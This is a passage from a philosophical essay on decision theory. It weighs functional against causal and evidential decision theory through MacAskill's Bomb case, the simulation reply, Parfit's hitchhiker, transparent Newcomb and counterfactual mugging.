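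In the MIRI exchange, imperfect prediction comes up in a case called XOR blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. She then gets a letter asking for $1,000 from an honest predictor, who sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Soares says she should refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. He adds that the problem works just as well with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and probably even 51% of the time if the termite damage costs enough more than the payment.

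This doesn't carry over to Bomb. Once the termite letter has arrived, refusing is the best act as well as the best policy, because paying costs the agent $1,000 and doesn't affect whether she has termites. If the predictor wrongly sends the letter to a refuser without termites, she throws it away and loses nothing. In Bomb, an agent who takes Left dies if the predictor wrongly predicted that she would take Right.

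Soares's correspondent raises roughly this objection later in the exchange. FDT may be best ex ante, the correspondent says, but if you care about your own life from here on, you should do whatever is best for you given what you know after hearing the news. Soares replies that it is in your interest to commit now to following FDT in problems that begin in the future. He concedes that no argument would persuade a true causalist to use anything but CDT in problems that have already begun. Bomb is such a problem, because the agent's predictor is long dead.

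### Doubting the description

Suppose you have firmly committed to taking Left, and you see a bomb. As the case is described, the only explanation is that the predictor made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. One commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* thought it more likely that you are misinformed about the predictor, and argued that you should take Right.

Bayes' rule shows how much more probable. Let d be your prior credence that the description is false and that Left contains a live bomb regardless of what anyone predicted. With credence 1 − d, you think the description is true. As a committed Left-taker, you would then find a bomb only if the predictor erred, so

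P(description false | bomb) = d / (d + (1 − d)ε)

Even if d, the chance of being misinformed, is only one in a billion, the probability that the description was false, given that a committed Left-taker finds a bomb, is about 1 − 10^-15. Of a trillion trillion committed Left-takers, about a million billion would find a bomb because the description was false, and one because the predictor had erred.

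If you update on this, you should take Right, because the bomb almost certainly has nothing to do with any prediction and so your decision procedure had no influence on whether it would be there. CDT and EDT already recommended Right, but the doubt might also lead someone who agrees with FDT about the case as described to take Right, if she updates her beliefs about whether she is in that case.

The doubt has much less effect on the ex ante comparison. It adds a chance d that a Left-taker burns whatever the predictor does. When ε is small enough to ignore, a Left-taker can expect to lose dB and a Right-taker 100(1 − d) + 100d, which is just $100. (The first term is the fee when the description is true, and the second is the fee when it is false.) Right becomes the better policy only if

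d > 100/B

When B is $10 million, FDT recommends Right only if d exceeds 1 in 100,000. At a doubt of one in a billion, taking Left costs one cent in expectation, compared with $100 for taking Right, so FDT still recommends Left.

This makes FDT's advice look worse than in the original case. An FDT agent who sees the bomb can work out that, given her commitment to taking Left, something other than a prediction almost certainly put it there. She still takes Left and burns, following a policy that benefits her only if the description is true. If she had been certain from the start that the bomb would be there whatever her policy, FDT would have recommended taking Right.

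However, few real people would be sure enough of the description for FDT to recommend Left. If you woke up in front of two boxes and a note from a dead predictor, you would surely give more than one chance in 100,000 to the possibility that someone had just put a bomb in a box. MacAskill's error rate hardly matters once there is any ordinary doubt about the setup. A doubt of one in a billion lowers the value of B at which FDT recommends Right from about $10^26 to $100 billion.

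The description could also be false in a way that favours Left, for example if the bomb is always a dud. A committed Left-taker who sees the bomb would then have to compare the chance that it is a dud with the chance that it is real and is there even though she takes Left. If B is $10 million, Left would be worth the risk only if she thought a dud was at least about 100,000 times as likely as a real bomb.

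### What the bomb tells you about yourself

The analysis so far assumes that the agent is certain she would take Left. Most people are less sure what they would do in front of a live bomb, and for them seeing one is mainly evidence about what they would do. The table gives the probability of each explanation after an agent has seen the bomb, with d set to one in a billion and ε to one in a trillion trillion.

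| Credence beforehand that she is a Left-taker | She is a Right-taker and the description is true | The description is false | She is a Left-taker and the predictor erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | almost 1 | 10^-15 |
| 0.999999 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 10^-18 |
| 0.5 | almost 1 | 2 × 10^-9 | 10^-24 |

Someone who was 99.9999% sure she would take Left should conclude, on seeing the bomb, that she was probably wrong about herself. The predictor almost always plants a bomb for Right-takers, so the bomb is far more likely to be there because she is one (a one-in-a-million chance beforehand) than because the description is false (one in a billion). She should doubt the description more than herself only if her confidence that she would take Left had exceeded about a billion to one.

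Learning that you are probably a Right-taker gives you no reason to take Right, because it only forecasts a choice you still have to make. But it does create a difficulty if you want to update on whether the description is true and then apply FDT's reasoning to whichever case you think you are in. If you are going to take Left, the bomb shows that the description is almost certainly false, so you should take Right. If you are going to take Right, the bomb is what you would expect if the description were true, so you should believe the description, and FDT then recommends Left. Whichever option you are going to take, this reasoning recommends the other. You can avoid the circle by updating fully, which leads to Right, or by not updating at all, which leads to Left if d is small enough.

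### Whether the agent may doubt the case

MacAskill can reply that the agent believes whatever the thought experiment stipulates. He stipulates that she is certain what each act would cause, and we can also stipulate that she is certain the description is true. Pointing out that all slopes have friction doesn't answer a physics question about a frictionless slope. Defenders of FDT also have little basis for objecting, since Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of a fair problem requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate.

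That reply seems right, but it requires near-certainty about the setup. A committed Left-taker can conclude that the predictor probably erred only if her doubt about the description was below one in a trillion trillion to begin with, and nobody is that sure of such a story. When people imagine the bomb and judge that they should take Right, they may be relying on ordinary doubts that the stipulation forbids. Given those doubts, Right is often the better policy even by FDT's standard. A defender of FDT could therefore explain why Left seems so wrong to people even though she thinks it is correct in the case as described.

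The explanation fails for the version with the fine. With a 1% error rate, FDT would recommend Right only if the doubt exceeded about 9%, and paying $1,000 instead of $100 looks wrong even to someone who trusts the description completely.

MacAskill could also keep the bomb and make the predictor less accurate. Suppose the predictor errs once in a million predictions, B is $10 million, and the chance that the description is false is still one in a billion. A Left-taker can expect to lose about $10 and a Right-taker about $100, so FDT recommends Left. A committed Left-taker who sees a bomb should now think there is only about a one in a thousand chance that the description is false. She can reasonably believe that the predictor has misread her, and FDT still recommends taking the bomb.

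## Checking the reply that you may be the simulation

You can accept MacAskill's whole description and still be unsure whether you are the person in front of the boxes or the simulation the predictor ran of that person. In the repaired case, the simulation also saw a bomb. If it was detailed enough to have experiences, they were just like yours are now, so you cannot tell which one you are from anything you see or remember.

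If you are the simulation, nobody has put a bomb anywhere yet, and the predictor is about to act on your choice. Taking Left burns nobody and almost certainly causes the predictor to leave the real box empty, which saves the real person $100. Because you may be the simulation, the payoff of Left is uncertain, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't tell you to take Right. This reply lets a defender of FDT accept MacAskill's principle and deny only that it applies to the agent in Bomb. Stuart Armstrong relied on it when he advised taking Left after reading the note.

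The idea that you may be the simulation is older than Bomb. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, cite versions from as early as 2005 and apply it to Newcomb's problem. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the person or the simulation. If you are the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If you are the person, one-boxing costs you $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better in expectation by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500. This calculation counts only the causal effects of your act, so a causal decision theorist could take one box without giving up her theory.

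### Counting everyone who sees a bomb

A self-locating belief is a belief about who or where you are. One standard way to form such a belief, which Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Thirding, is to count observers. On this method, your credence that you are the simulation is the expected number of simulated people who see a bomb, divided by the expected number of all people who see one.

In Bomb, the simulation always sees a bomb. If you are a Left-taker, the real you sees one only when the predictor errs, which has probability ε. The expected number of observers who see a bomb is then 1 + ε, and your credence that you are real should be ε/(1 + ε), or about one in a trillion trillion. If you are a Right-taker, the real you sees a bomb with probability 1 − ε, so your credence that you are real should be (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), or about a half.

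This way of counting is controversial. A rival method, halfing, divides your credence among the ways things might have gone, then divides each possibility's share among the observers in that possibility. In Bomb the choice of method hardly matters. Under halfing, a Left-taker's credence that she is real is ε/2, and a Right-taker's is still about a half.

Suppose the agent follows CDT and cares about what happens to the real person, whether she is that person or the simulation. She works out what her own act would cause, holding fixed what the other does. As before, assume she would take Left if it were empty. The table leaves out terms that are negligible when ε is tiny.

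| | You expect to take Left | You expect to take Right |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that you are the simulation | almost 1 | about 1/2 |
| If you are the simulation, taking Left instead of Right | saves the real person B | saves the real person $100 |
| If you are real, taking Left instead of Right | costs you B − $100 | costs you B − $100 |
| CDT recommends | Left | Right, if B is above $200 |

If the simulation of a Left-taker took Right, the predictor would plant a bomb in Left, and the real person, being a Left-taker, would take Left and burn. The simulation therefore saves B by taking Left. The simulation of a Right-taker saves only the $100 fee by taking Left. A Right-taker who considers switching to Left therefore has a one-half chance of saving $100 and a one-half chance of losing B − $100, so she should stay with Right if B exceeds $200.

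Both policies are therefore stable, since an agent who expects to follow either one has no reason to depart from it. The simulation reply permits a causalist to take Left, but requires it only when the contents of the box are less than twice as bad as the fee. Burning to death and the $1,000 fine are both much more than twice as bad, so the reply doesn't require Left in either case.

CDT is even less help to someone unsure what she will do. If B is $10 million, CDT recommends Left if she thinks her chance of taking Left is above a threshold of almost exactly one half, and Right if she thinks it is below. So it recommends whichever box she already thought she was more likely to take.

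More simulations would not help either. Suppose the predictor ran a thousand and acted on one of them, picked at random. A Right-taker would then be 99.9% sure of being simulated, but a simulated Right-taker's choice would have only one chance in a thousand of affecting the real box, so the threshold would still be $200.

### Which policies CDT can endorse

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this method extends. They call a policy ratifiable if a CDT agent who expects to follow it has no reason to do anything else, and they allow policies that randomise. Their main result is that, under suitable self-locating beliefs, the policy with the highest ex ante expected utility is always ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if the initial rate of change in ex ante expected utility is zero or negative when probability shifts toward any act. A policy that is only better than those near it can also pass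 this test, and so can one that is worse than all those near it, because the rate of change can be zero there too.

We can apply the test to Bomb. Let p be the probability that you take Left on seeing a bomb, and suppose that the simulation and the real you randomise separately. If we ignore the predictor's errors, the chance of a real bomb is 1 − p, and ex ante expected utility is

−(1 − p) × [pB + 100(1 − p)]

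This is 0 if you always take Left and −100 if you always take Right. Near p = 0 its slope is 200 − B, so when B is above $200, a Right-taker who became slightly more likely to take Left would do worse. Always taking Right is therefore a local maximum, though a lower one than always taking Left. The minimum is close to p = 1/2, where the real you burns about one time in four. The slope is zero there, so CDT can endorse this policy too, although it is the worst one available.

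An example in the paper behaves in the same way. Dorothea and her twin Theodora, arrested for robbing a bank, must each decide whether to testify against the other. A drug makes Theodora face the decision twice without remembering the first time, and she protects Dorothea only if she stays silent both times. The chance that Theodora stays silent on each occasion depends on Dorothea's own chance of staying silent. Dorothea can interpret the formula relating the two as Theodora simulating her three times on each occasion and, with probability 5/6, doing what the majority of the simulations do. This makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is real is 1/7. CDT can endorse three policies for her: always testifying, staying silent with probability about 0.88, and staying silent with probability about 0.36. The second is the best of all possible policies ex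 ante, and the third is the worst.

CDT can also recommend Left in Bomb when Left is a bad policy. Suppose the predictor is wrong one time in ten and B is $10 million. Judged in advance, a Left-taker loses $1 million on average and a Right-taker loses $90, so FDT recommends Right. But a Left-taker who sees a bomb thinks she is the simulation with probability 10/11. If she is, taking Left lowers the chance of a real bomb from 90% to 10%, and she expects the real person to take Left whether or not it holds a bomb. CDT therefore recommends that she keep taking Left.

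Cooper and colleagues show that the method of counting simulations works exactly when the predictor's behaviour can be written as a rule applied to some number of sampled choices, as it can in Bomb with a single sample. They extend the method to any case where the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities. When the agent might see any of several things, as in Bomb, they apply the method to each observation separately.

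The result can fail if the predictor's behaviour jumps, as it would if the predictor planted a bomb for anybody with the slightest chance of taking Right. MacAskill doesn't say how his predictor treats people who randomise. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a jump, CDT can't endorse the best policy under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and regard her act as making the copy more likely to do the same. Second, she must give no credence to being someone who, given her policy, has no chance of existing. They also show that they need the assumption that copies randomise independently.

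Even where the result holds, it gives causalists a defence of taking Left but does not defend FDT. As Cooper and colleagues point out, an agent in their approach influences either the prediction or the physical act, depending on whether she is the simulation or the real agent. An FDT agent treats her decision as settling both, so she never has to ask which she is. The lower summit is also irrelevant to her, because she never considers taking Left while her simulation takes Right.

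### Whether you could know that you are real

MacAskill can try to remove the doubt by stipulating that the agent knows she is the real person. The LessWrong post *FDT only applies to embedded agents* argues that he can't. Your belief that the predictor can foresee your act needs a basis. Your act came after the prediction and didn't cause it, so both must depend on something earlier, which the post calls your code. The predictor can know your code only if it is part of her world. You are therefore an embedded agent, part of the world you are reasoning about, and you would have to stand outside that world to know that nobody was simulating it. The post allows that in everyday life you can be 99% confident that nobody is, but holds that a nearly perfect predictor should make you less confident.

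This may be right about what an agent could prove from the inside. But a thought experiment can stipulate that an agent has a true belief without explaining how she could check it, as MacAskill does when he makes her certain that the bomb is live. He also doesn't need certainty here. An agent who takes Right has only 50% credence that she is the simulation, so under the version of his principle that allows for doubt, she should still take Right whenever B is above $200.

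The same post claims too much about the rewritten case, Bomb*. It says that once we rule out a mistake about the predictor's skill, a malicious predictor and a misunderstanding, the only explanation left for the bomb is that you are in a simulation. But people who take Right find a real bomb almost every time, so another explanation is that you will take Right. Only someone already sure that she would take Left can rule this out, and even she might be facing a real bomb because of a rare error by the predictor.

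Bentham's Bulldog more simply stipulates that the simulated algorithm isn't conscious. You are conscious, so you know that you aren't it. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* raises a possible answer: any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious, which would make the stipulation impossible. But this claim about the nature of minds is contested, and a defence of Left that relies on it fails if the claim is false.

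A defender could also point out that an accurate simulation, conscious or not, would go through the same argument, conclude that it was real, and take Right, so the predictor would plant the bomb. That is true, and it means that people who accept the argument will usually lose $100. But it doesn't show that the argument is wrong when a conscious person uses it.

The reply also works only if the simulation sees exactly what you see. If the predictor showed it a bomb with a red casing and yours is blue, you can tell that you are the real person, however accurate her forecast was. Cooper and colleagues raise the same problem with twins who wear differently coloured shoes. An agent who can tell herself apart from her copy won't think that she might be the copy, and CDT may then be unable to endorse the best policy. This is one reason why they allow an agent to think that she might be someone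 with different observations.

### An agent who cares only about herself

The reasoning so far assumes that the simulation wants the real person to do well. Wei Dai, in his comments on MacAskill's essay, considers an agent with what he calls indexical selfishness, who cares only about herself, whether she is the simulation or the real person. On seeing the bomb, she reasons that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because the simulation will end as soon as she makes it. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. She should therefore take Right, however unlikely it is that she is real.

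Wei Dai thinks that humans plausibly have such values, and that UDT can't represent them. UDT's utility function ranks possible histories of the world. An indexically selfish person ranks "centred" histories, which also contain a pointer that marks one person as "me". Two centred histories can agree about every event and differ only in whether you are the simulation or the person who burns, and a function that ranks plain histories must rank them equally. UDT therefore forces an agent to be altruistic toward her copies. Wei Dai considers this a defect in a theory for humans but not in one for AI systems, because he sees no sense in giving AI systems selfish values.

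Bentham's Bulldog gives this as his second rebuttal. He says decision theory generally assumes that people are self-interested, so if he were the algorithm he would care about himself as an algorithm and not about the version in the real world. Decision theory itself doesn't require this assumption, since utility counts everything an agent cares about, and somebody might well care about the person whose life she remembers. If a Left-taker is the simulation, taking Left spares the real person B, and she is a trillion trillion times as likely to be the simulation as to be real. Left is therefore the better choice as long as she gives the real person's interests more than about a trillion-trillionth of the weight she gives her own.

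However, MacAskill needs only one agent for whom FDT gives the wrong answer, and he can choose one who gives no weight to the real person's interests. A theory of rational choice is supposed to tell people how to pursue the values they have, even if those values are unattractive.

The commenter who had suggested that a selfish person should bind herself to Left before opening her eyes then tried to show that UDT could accommodate her after all. If she failed to bind herself and now sees the bomb, she could adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only copies in exactly that position. This function ranks plain histories, and the commenter expected UDT to recommend Right with it. Wei Dai saw nothing wrong with the construction, but replied that she would no longer be indexically selfish. She would be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way. She might not want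 to make that change without much more thought, and she probably couldn't make it binding without some futuristic means of altering herself.

The commenter also proposed a general rule for simple worlds like Bomb, that an indexically selfish agent would want to commit to UDT with a utility function that adds up what she would want as each of the people she might be. In Bomb, this gives the real person's interests full weight, which again favors Left. The commenter admitted that the rule becomes confusing in messier worlds, where two agents whom the utility function can't distinguish may be about to make different decisions. Even in Bomb, the rule describes what she would want to commit to, and Wei Dai's selfish agent has made no commitment.

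### A predictor who doesn't simulate

The predictor might not need a simulation. A mathematician can sometimes prove what a program will print without running it, and a predictor with a complete description of your decision procedure might prove that it outputs "Right" when you see a bomb. Her prediction would still depend on your procedure in the way FDT requires, so FDT would still recommend Left. But only the real you would ever see a bomb. On the ordinary way of counting observers, you could then be certain that you were real, so the payoff of Left would again be certain and Guaranteed Payoffs would apply. Bomb*, which drops the simulation, allows a predictor of this kind.

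A commenter under *FDT only applies to embedded agents* makes a similar point with a cruder predictor, a statistical model with a hundred parameters that can predict people's moves in rock paper scissors after a few rounds. The post's author replies that such a model captures only quick, habitual responses, and that she could defeat it by picking her moves with an outside source of randomness. But the version of Bomb with the $1,000 fine requires only a predictor that is wrong less than 9.1% of the time, and a model could predict your reasoning that accurately while being far too simple to have experiences.

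Cooper and colleagues suggest that you should perhaps think you might be the prediction even if the predictor ran no simulation. They argue that whether you identify with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions, so if you are sure it will act exactly as you do, you should treat it as an exact copy of yourself. They also give a method for assigning these beliefs that doesn't mention simulations. It weights each thing that depends on your policy by how strongly that thing responds to changes in the policy, and it supports the same policies as the methods that use simulations.

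For the predictor with the proof, this would mean having a credence of about a half that you are a step in her reasoning if you expect to take Right, and nearly 1 if you expect to take Left. This is hard to see as an ordinary belief about who you are, since a proof cannot see a bomb or wonder about anything. If you reject it, you can be certain that you are the person in front of the boxes, and the reply gives you no reason to take Left.

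## Comparing Bomb with other cases of accepting a known loss

If the agent in Bomb is certain that she is the real person and that the bomb is live, Guaranteed Payoffs applies to her and forbids Left. A defender of FDT can still attack the principle by finding cases where a sensible person would accept a loss she could avoid. The best-known example is a traveller who promised to pay for a rescue and is now safe. If she ought to pay, Guaranteed Payoffs is false, and MacAskill needs another reason to reject Left.

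### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert and that he stops the only other driver, a stranger. He offers the stranger a great reward for a lift home, but can't pay until they arrive. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

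Deciding to keep his promise would get him home, but Parfit argues that you can't decide to do something you know you won't do. To promise honestly, he would have to be someone who sometimes acts against his own interest.

Yudkowsky and Soares add a predictor and definite sums to Parfit's story. Their traveller is dying in the desert, and for her, dying would be equivalent to losing $1,000,000. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy.

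If the driver is equally accurate about travellers who would pay and travellers who wouldn't, she rescues 99% of the payers, who lose $1,000 each, and leaves 1% to die. A payer's average loss is therefore 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. She leaves 99% of the refusers to die, so a refuser's average loss is $990,000.

Once the traveller reaches the city, she is certain that she is safe and that paying would gain her nothing and cost her $1,000. Under CDT and EDT she should keep the money, while under FDT she should pay. If her decision procedure returned "keep the money" in the city, she would have known this in the desert, so her promise would have been a lie, and the driver would probably have noticed.

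The example tests Guaranteed Payoffs only if the traveller cares about nothing except her life and her money. If she would hate to break her word, paying might be the better option for her, in which case following the principle would mean paying.

### The same choice with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that paying the driver is "precisely equivalent" to taking one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which they credit to Drescher (2006). In both cases, someone provides a large benefit only if she expects the agent to give up $1,000 after learning that she has provided it.

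We can check the equivalence by adding $1,001,000 to every outcome in the desert. Adding the same sum to every outcome can't change which policy has the higher expected utility.

| Outcome in the desert | Value | Value plus $1,001,000 | Matching outcome with the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver leaves her | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 | The million is missing and she takes the $1,000 |
| The driver rescues her and she pays | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | She sees the million and leaves the $1,000 |
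| The driver rescues her and she doesn't pay | $0 | $1,001,000 | She sees the million and takes both |

If the predictor is also right 99% of the time, being someone who leaves the $1,000 behind is worth $979,010 more than being someone who takes both boxes. Being someone who pays in the desert case has exactly the same advantage over being someone who doesn't.

Yet many people think the traveller should pay, while the most common view about the transparent boxes is that you should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently because the visible money stands out in one and death in the desert in the other, or because they are reluctant to betray someone who saved their life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. A critic could instead conclude that the boxes are the cleaner test, because the agent there has made no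 promise and owes nobody thanks.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which you are asked to pay but, unlike the hitchhiker, have received nothing in return. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails.

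You had not heard of this game before the toss, so you could not commit to paying in advance, and you will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands tails in almost every branch of the quantum multiverse, so you can't think of the $100 as buying $10,000 for another version of you.

Before the toss, being a payer was worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and being a refuser was worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, you should refuse under CDT and EDT and pay under UDT. Under FDT's equation, you should also pay, because the sum still includes the possibility of heads after you have learned that the coin landed tails.

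Nesov admitted that paying seems absurd at this point and asked his readers whether it is really an example of "winning". The readers disagreed with each other. One imagined Omega announcing that you had just missed $10,000 because you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were a payer, and the reader argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays, you should pay when the time comes. Another replied that in Nesov's case the coin has already landed tails, so paying can't improve anyone's chance of getting the $10,000.

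A third reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If you thought beforehand that the predictor you would meet had more than about a one in three chance of being No-mega, refusing would be the better policy. So the figure of $4,950 depends on what other predictors you might have met.

Vaniver's bet has nearly the same structure as Omega's case: someone who pays her losses loses $1 on a wrong call and wins $2 on a correct one. But Vaniver's predictor offers you the bet before the coin toss, so paying feels like settling a gambling debt, whereas Omega never asked whether you wanted to play. Someone who would pay Vaniver's predictor but not Omega may be responding to the agreement rather than the expected value.

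### How often the loss arrives

The table compares these cases with Bomb, assuming that burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million. Each row shows the policy that FDT or UDT recommends.

| Case | What the agent knows when she chooses | What she gives up by following the policy | What the policy gains ex ante | How often someone with the policy faces the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | She is safe in the city | $1,000 | $979,010 | 99% of the time |
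| Transparent Newcomb | Both boxes are full | $1,000 | $979,010 | 99% of the time |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed tails | $100 | $4,950 | Half the time |
| Vaniver's bet | She called the coin wrongly | $1 | $0.50 | Half the time |
| Bomb | There is a live bomb in Left | $9,999,900 | Almost $100 | Once in 10^24 times |

The traveller pays $1,000 for every rescue. In Bomb, the loss is far larger than the policy's gain, so the policy is worth having only because the loss almost never happens.

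### The companions argument

Philosophers sometimes defend a suspect claim by pointing out that an objection to it would also rule out something its critics accept. The defence of Left takes this form:

1. If Guaranteed Payoffs is true, the rescued traveller shouldn't pay the driver.
2. She should pay the driver.
3. Therefore Guaranteed Payoffs is false and can't be a reason to reject Left.

Stuart Armstrong made this objection in his comments on MacAskill's essay. Heighn goes further in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that taking Left is "just as rational as paying in Parfit's Hitchhiker". On this view, telling a Left-taker that there is a bomb in the box is as irrelevant as telling the traveller that she is already in town, because she would never have got there if she were the kind of person who acted on that fact.

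Step 1 is hard to dispute. The traveller knows where she is and what each option will lead to, which is all the principle requires, and we can stipulate that she has no feelings about promises. So if she should pay, the argument against Guaranteed Payoffs succeeds.

The argument doesn't establish Heighn's further claim that taking Left is as rational as paying. Rejecting a general principle removes one reason against taking Left, but burning yourself to death could be irrational for some other reason. Heighn needs the two cases to be alike in every relevant respect. Critics can respond by denying that the traveller should pay, or by finding a relevant difference between her and the agent in Bomb.

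### Refusing to pay

Someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs can say that the traveller ought to keep her $1,000. Parfit derives this answer from what he calls the Self-interest Theory, on which it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. The theory also implies that the traveller would be better off if she were trustworthy. The two claims are consistent because a disposition that is good to have can lead to irrational acts.

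Schwarz gives the corresponding answer about the transparent boxes. He thinks it is rational to take both, although he accepts that nearly everyone who takes only one leaves with $1 million and most people who take both leave with $1,000. He admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement from neutral premises.

He does question whether FDT agents do better. If two people are looking at the same boxes, the one who takes both leaves with $1,000 more, whether or not the million is there. FDT agents do better only if we also count how they usually find boxes that contain the million. Likewise, among those who reach the city, a refuser is $1,000 richer than a payer. But if a thousand of each set out, about 990 payers and only ten refusers arrive.

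This position is consistent, but many people will find it easier to believe that Guaranteed Payoffs has exceptions than that the traveller should keep the money. Critics therefore need to explain why paying seems so clearly right.

Schwarz suggests an explanation in discussing another case, where two clones must each decide whether to confess to a crime. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. If each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, both should stay silent according to CDT. Schwarz would therefore build a successful agent by giving a CDT agent some concern for others rather than by replacing CDT. Such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks that situation practically never arises in a world like ours.

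The same remedy works in the desert case. A traveller who would rather lose $1,000 than break her word will pay under CDT, and the driver will believe her. Heighn objects that changing what an agent wants doesn't solve the original problem, just as defining the opening position as a win doesn't improve a chess program's play.

Heighn is right that an honest traveller faces a different problem from a purely selfish one, but Schwarz's suggestion can still explain the intuition that the traveller should pay. Most people care about keeping promises and repaying kindness, and they may find it hard to ignore those feelings when they imagine themselves in the city. If so, their intuition gives little support to FDT.

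### Whether the policy has paid off

A critic who thinks the traveller should pay even if she is selfish can look for a difference between her and the agent in Bomb. One is that the traveller is alive because she is a payer. If she had been a refuser, the driver would almost certainly have left her to die, so she is far better off even after paying $1,000. A Left-taker who finds a bomb, however, has gained nothing from being a Left-taker. If she had been a Right-taker, she would have lost at most $100.

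The traveller pays when her policy has worked, whereas the Left-taker burns when hers has failed. If the driver never made a mistake, every traveller with a policy of paying would have to pay, but no Left-taker would ever burn if the predictor in Bomb were equally reliable.

This difference is real, but it can't be used to defend Guaranteed Payoffs, which makes no exception for agents who have benefited from their policies. The critic needs a weaker principle, perhaps that you should accept a known loss only if being disposed to accept it has left you better off than you would otherwise have been. David Gauthier proposes roughly the same test for keeping a commitment.

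On this weaker principle, you pay the driver and leave the $1,000 in its transparent box, but you refuse Omega and take Right in Bomb. Many people would be happy with that combination, but it costs you money because predictors respond to what you would do. In the mugging, Omega would give you nothing on heads, so the principle costs you $4,950 in expectation before the coin is flipped. In Bomb, it costs you about $100.

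The principle is justified in treating Bomb like the mugging, because we can turn the mugging into Bomb. Suppose Omega's coin lands tails with probability ε, one in a trillion trillion. On heads, Omega gives you $100 if you would have burned yourself to death on tails, a loss of B. Before the toss, agreeing to burn is worth 100(1 − ε) − εB more than refusing, which is exactly the advantage that a Left-taker has over a Right-taker in Bomb. The coin then lands tails.

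The main difference is that the agent's policy doesn't affect how the coin lands, whereas a policy of taking Left makes it extremely unlikely that she will see a bomb. A defender of FDT might therefore find Left easier to justify than paying Omega. But in both cases the agent has already reached the unlucky branch, where she has gained nothing from her policy.

So the companions argument has a problem when a defender uses it to support Left itself. People widely agree that the traveller should pay, but her situation differs from Bomb in a way that could matter. The mugging is much closer to Bomb, but there is no similar agreement that you should pay Omega.

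A commenter on LessWrong suggests a version that brings them closer together. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. Paying never causes you to receive the $10,000, because that depends on what you would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Yet someone who always pays gains $9,900, while someone who always refuses gets nothing.

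This is a good argument for giving some weight to what you would have done in other circumstances. But in this version of the mugging, a payer ends up better off than a refuser however the coin lands, so the weaker principle also recommends paying. The argument therefore doesn't settle the original mugging or Bomb.

The weaker principle lacks a justification. The traveller has already been rescued whether or not she pays, so a causalist will ask why a past benefit should affect her choice now. A defender of FDT will ask why a benefit she received should count if one she had an excellent chance of receiving doesn't. She may owe the driver for the rescue, but that is a moral reason, and it doesn't apply to someone looking at two full boxes.

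### The severed leg

Bentham's Bulldog imagines a sleeper whom a predictor wakes only if she expects him to cut off his own leg thirty years later. This case, which has the structure of the hitchhiker case rather than Bomb, raises a further problem for the weaker principle. The sleeper is awake because he would cut off his leg, so his policy has worked, and nearly everyone with that policy eventually faces the loss. If a past benefit is enough reason to pay the driver, it should also be enough reason to cut off the leg. A critic who relies on that reason for paying the driver can't then use the sleeper as a counterexample to FDT.

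Heighn's reply about the traveller also applies to the sleeper. If you were the kind of person who kept the leg because you were already awake, the predictor would almost certainly have left you asleep. Someone who accepts this reasoning for the traveller in the city but rejects it for the sleeper needs to explain why it fails in the second case.

One possible explanation is the size of the loss. Suppose instead that the predictor wakes you only if she expects you to burn $1,000 thirty years later. This is like the hitchhiker case, but without a promise or a rescuer. If you would pay the driver but wouldn't burn the money, the promise probably persuaded you to pay. If you would burn the money but wouldn't cut off the leg, you seem to be judging the loss by how bad it is when it happens, as people do when they reject Left.

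### Schwarz's procreation case

Schwarz's own example has a similar structure but replaces the predictor with a parent. You are deciding whether to have children and know that having them would make your life miserable. You also have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there would be a good chance you never existed, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. CDT recommends against it, and Schwarz points out that CDT agents in this case have much better lives.

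In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn values a life without children at $1,000,000 and a life with them at $100,000, and assumes that the father's choice matches an FDT agent's 99% of the time. For the FDT agent, having children is worth 0.99 × 100,000 = $99,000, and not having them is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000. A CDT agent takes it as given that his father had children, so he expects $1,000,000 if he has none.

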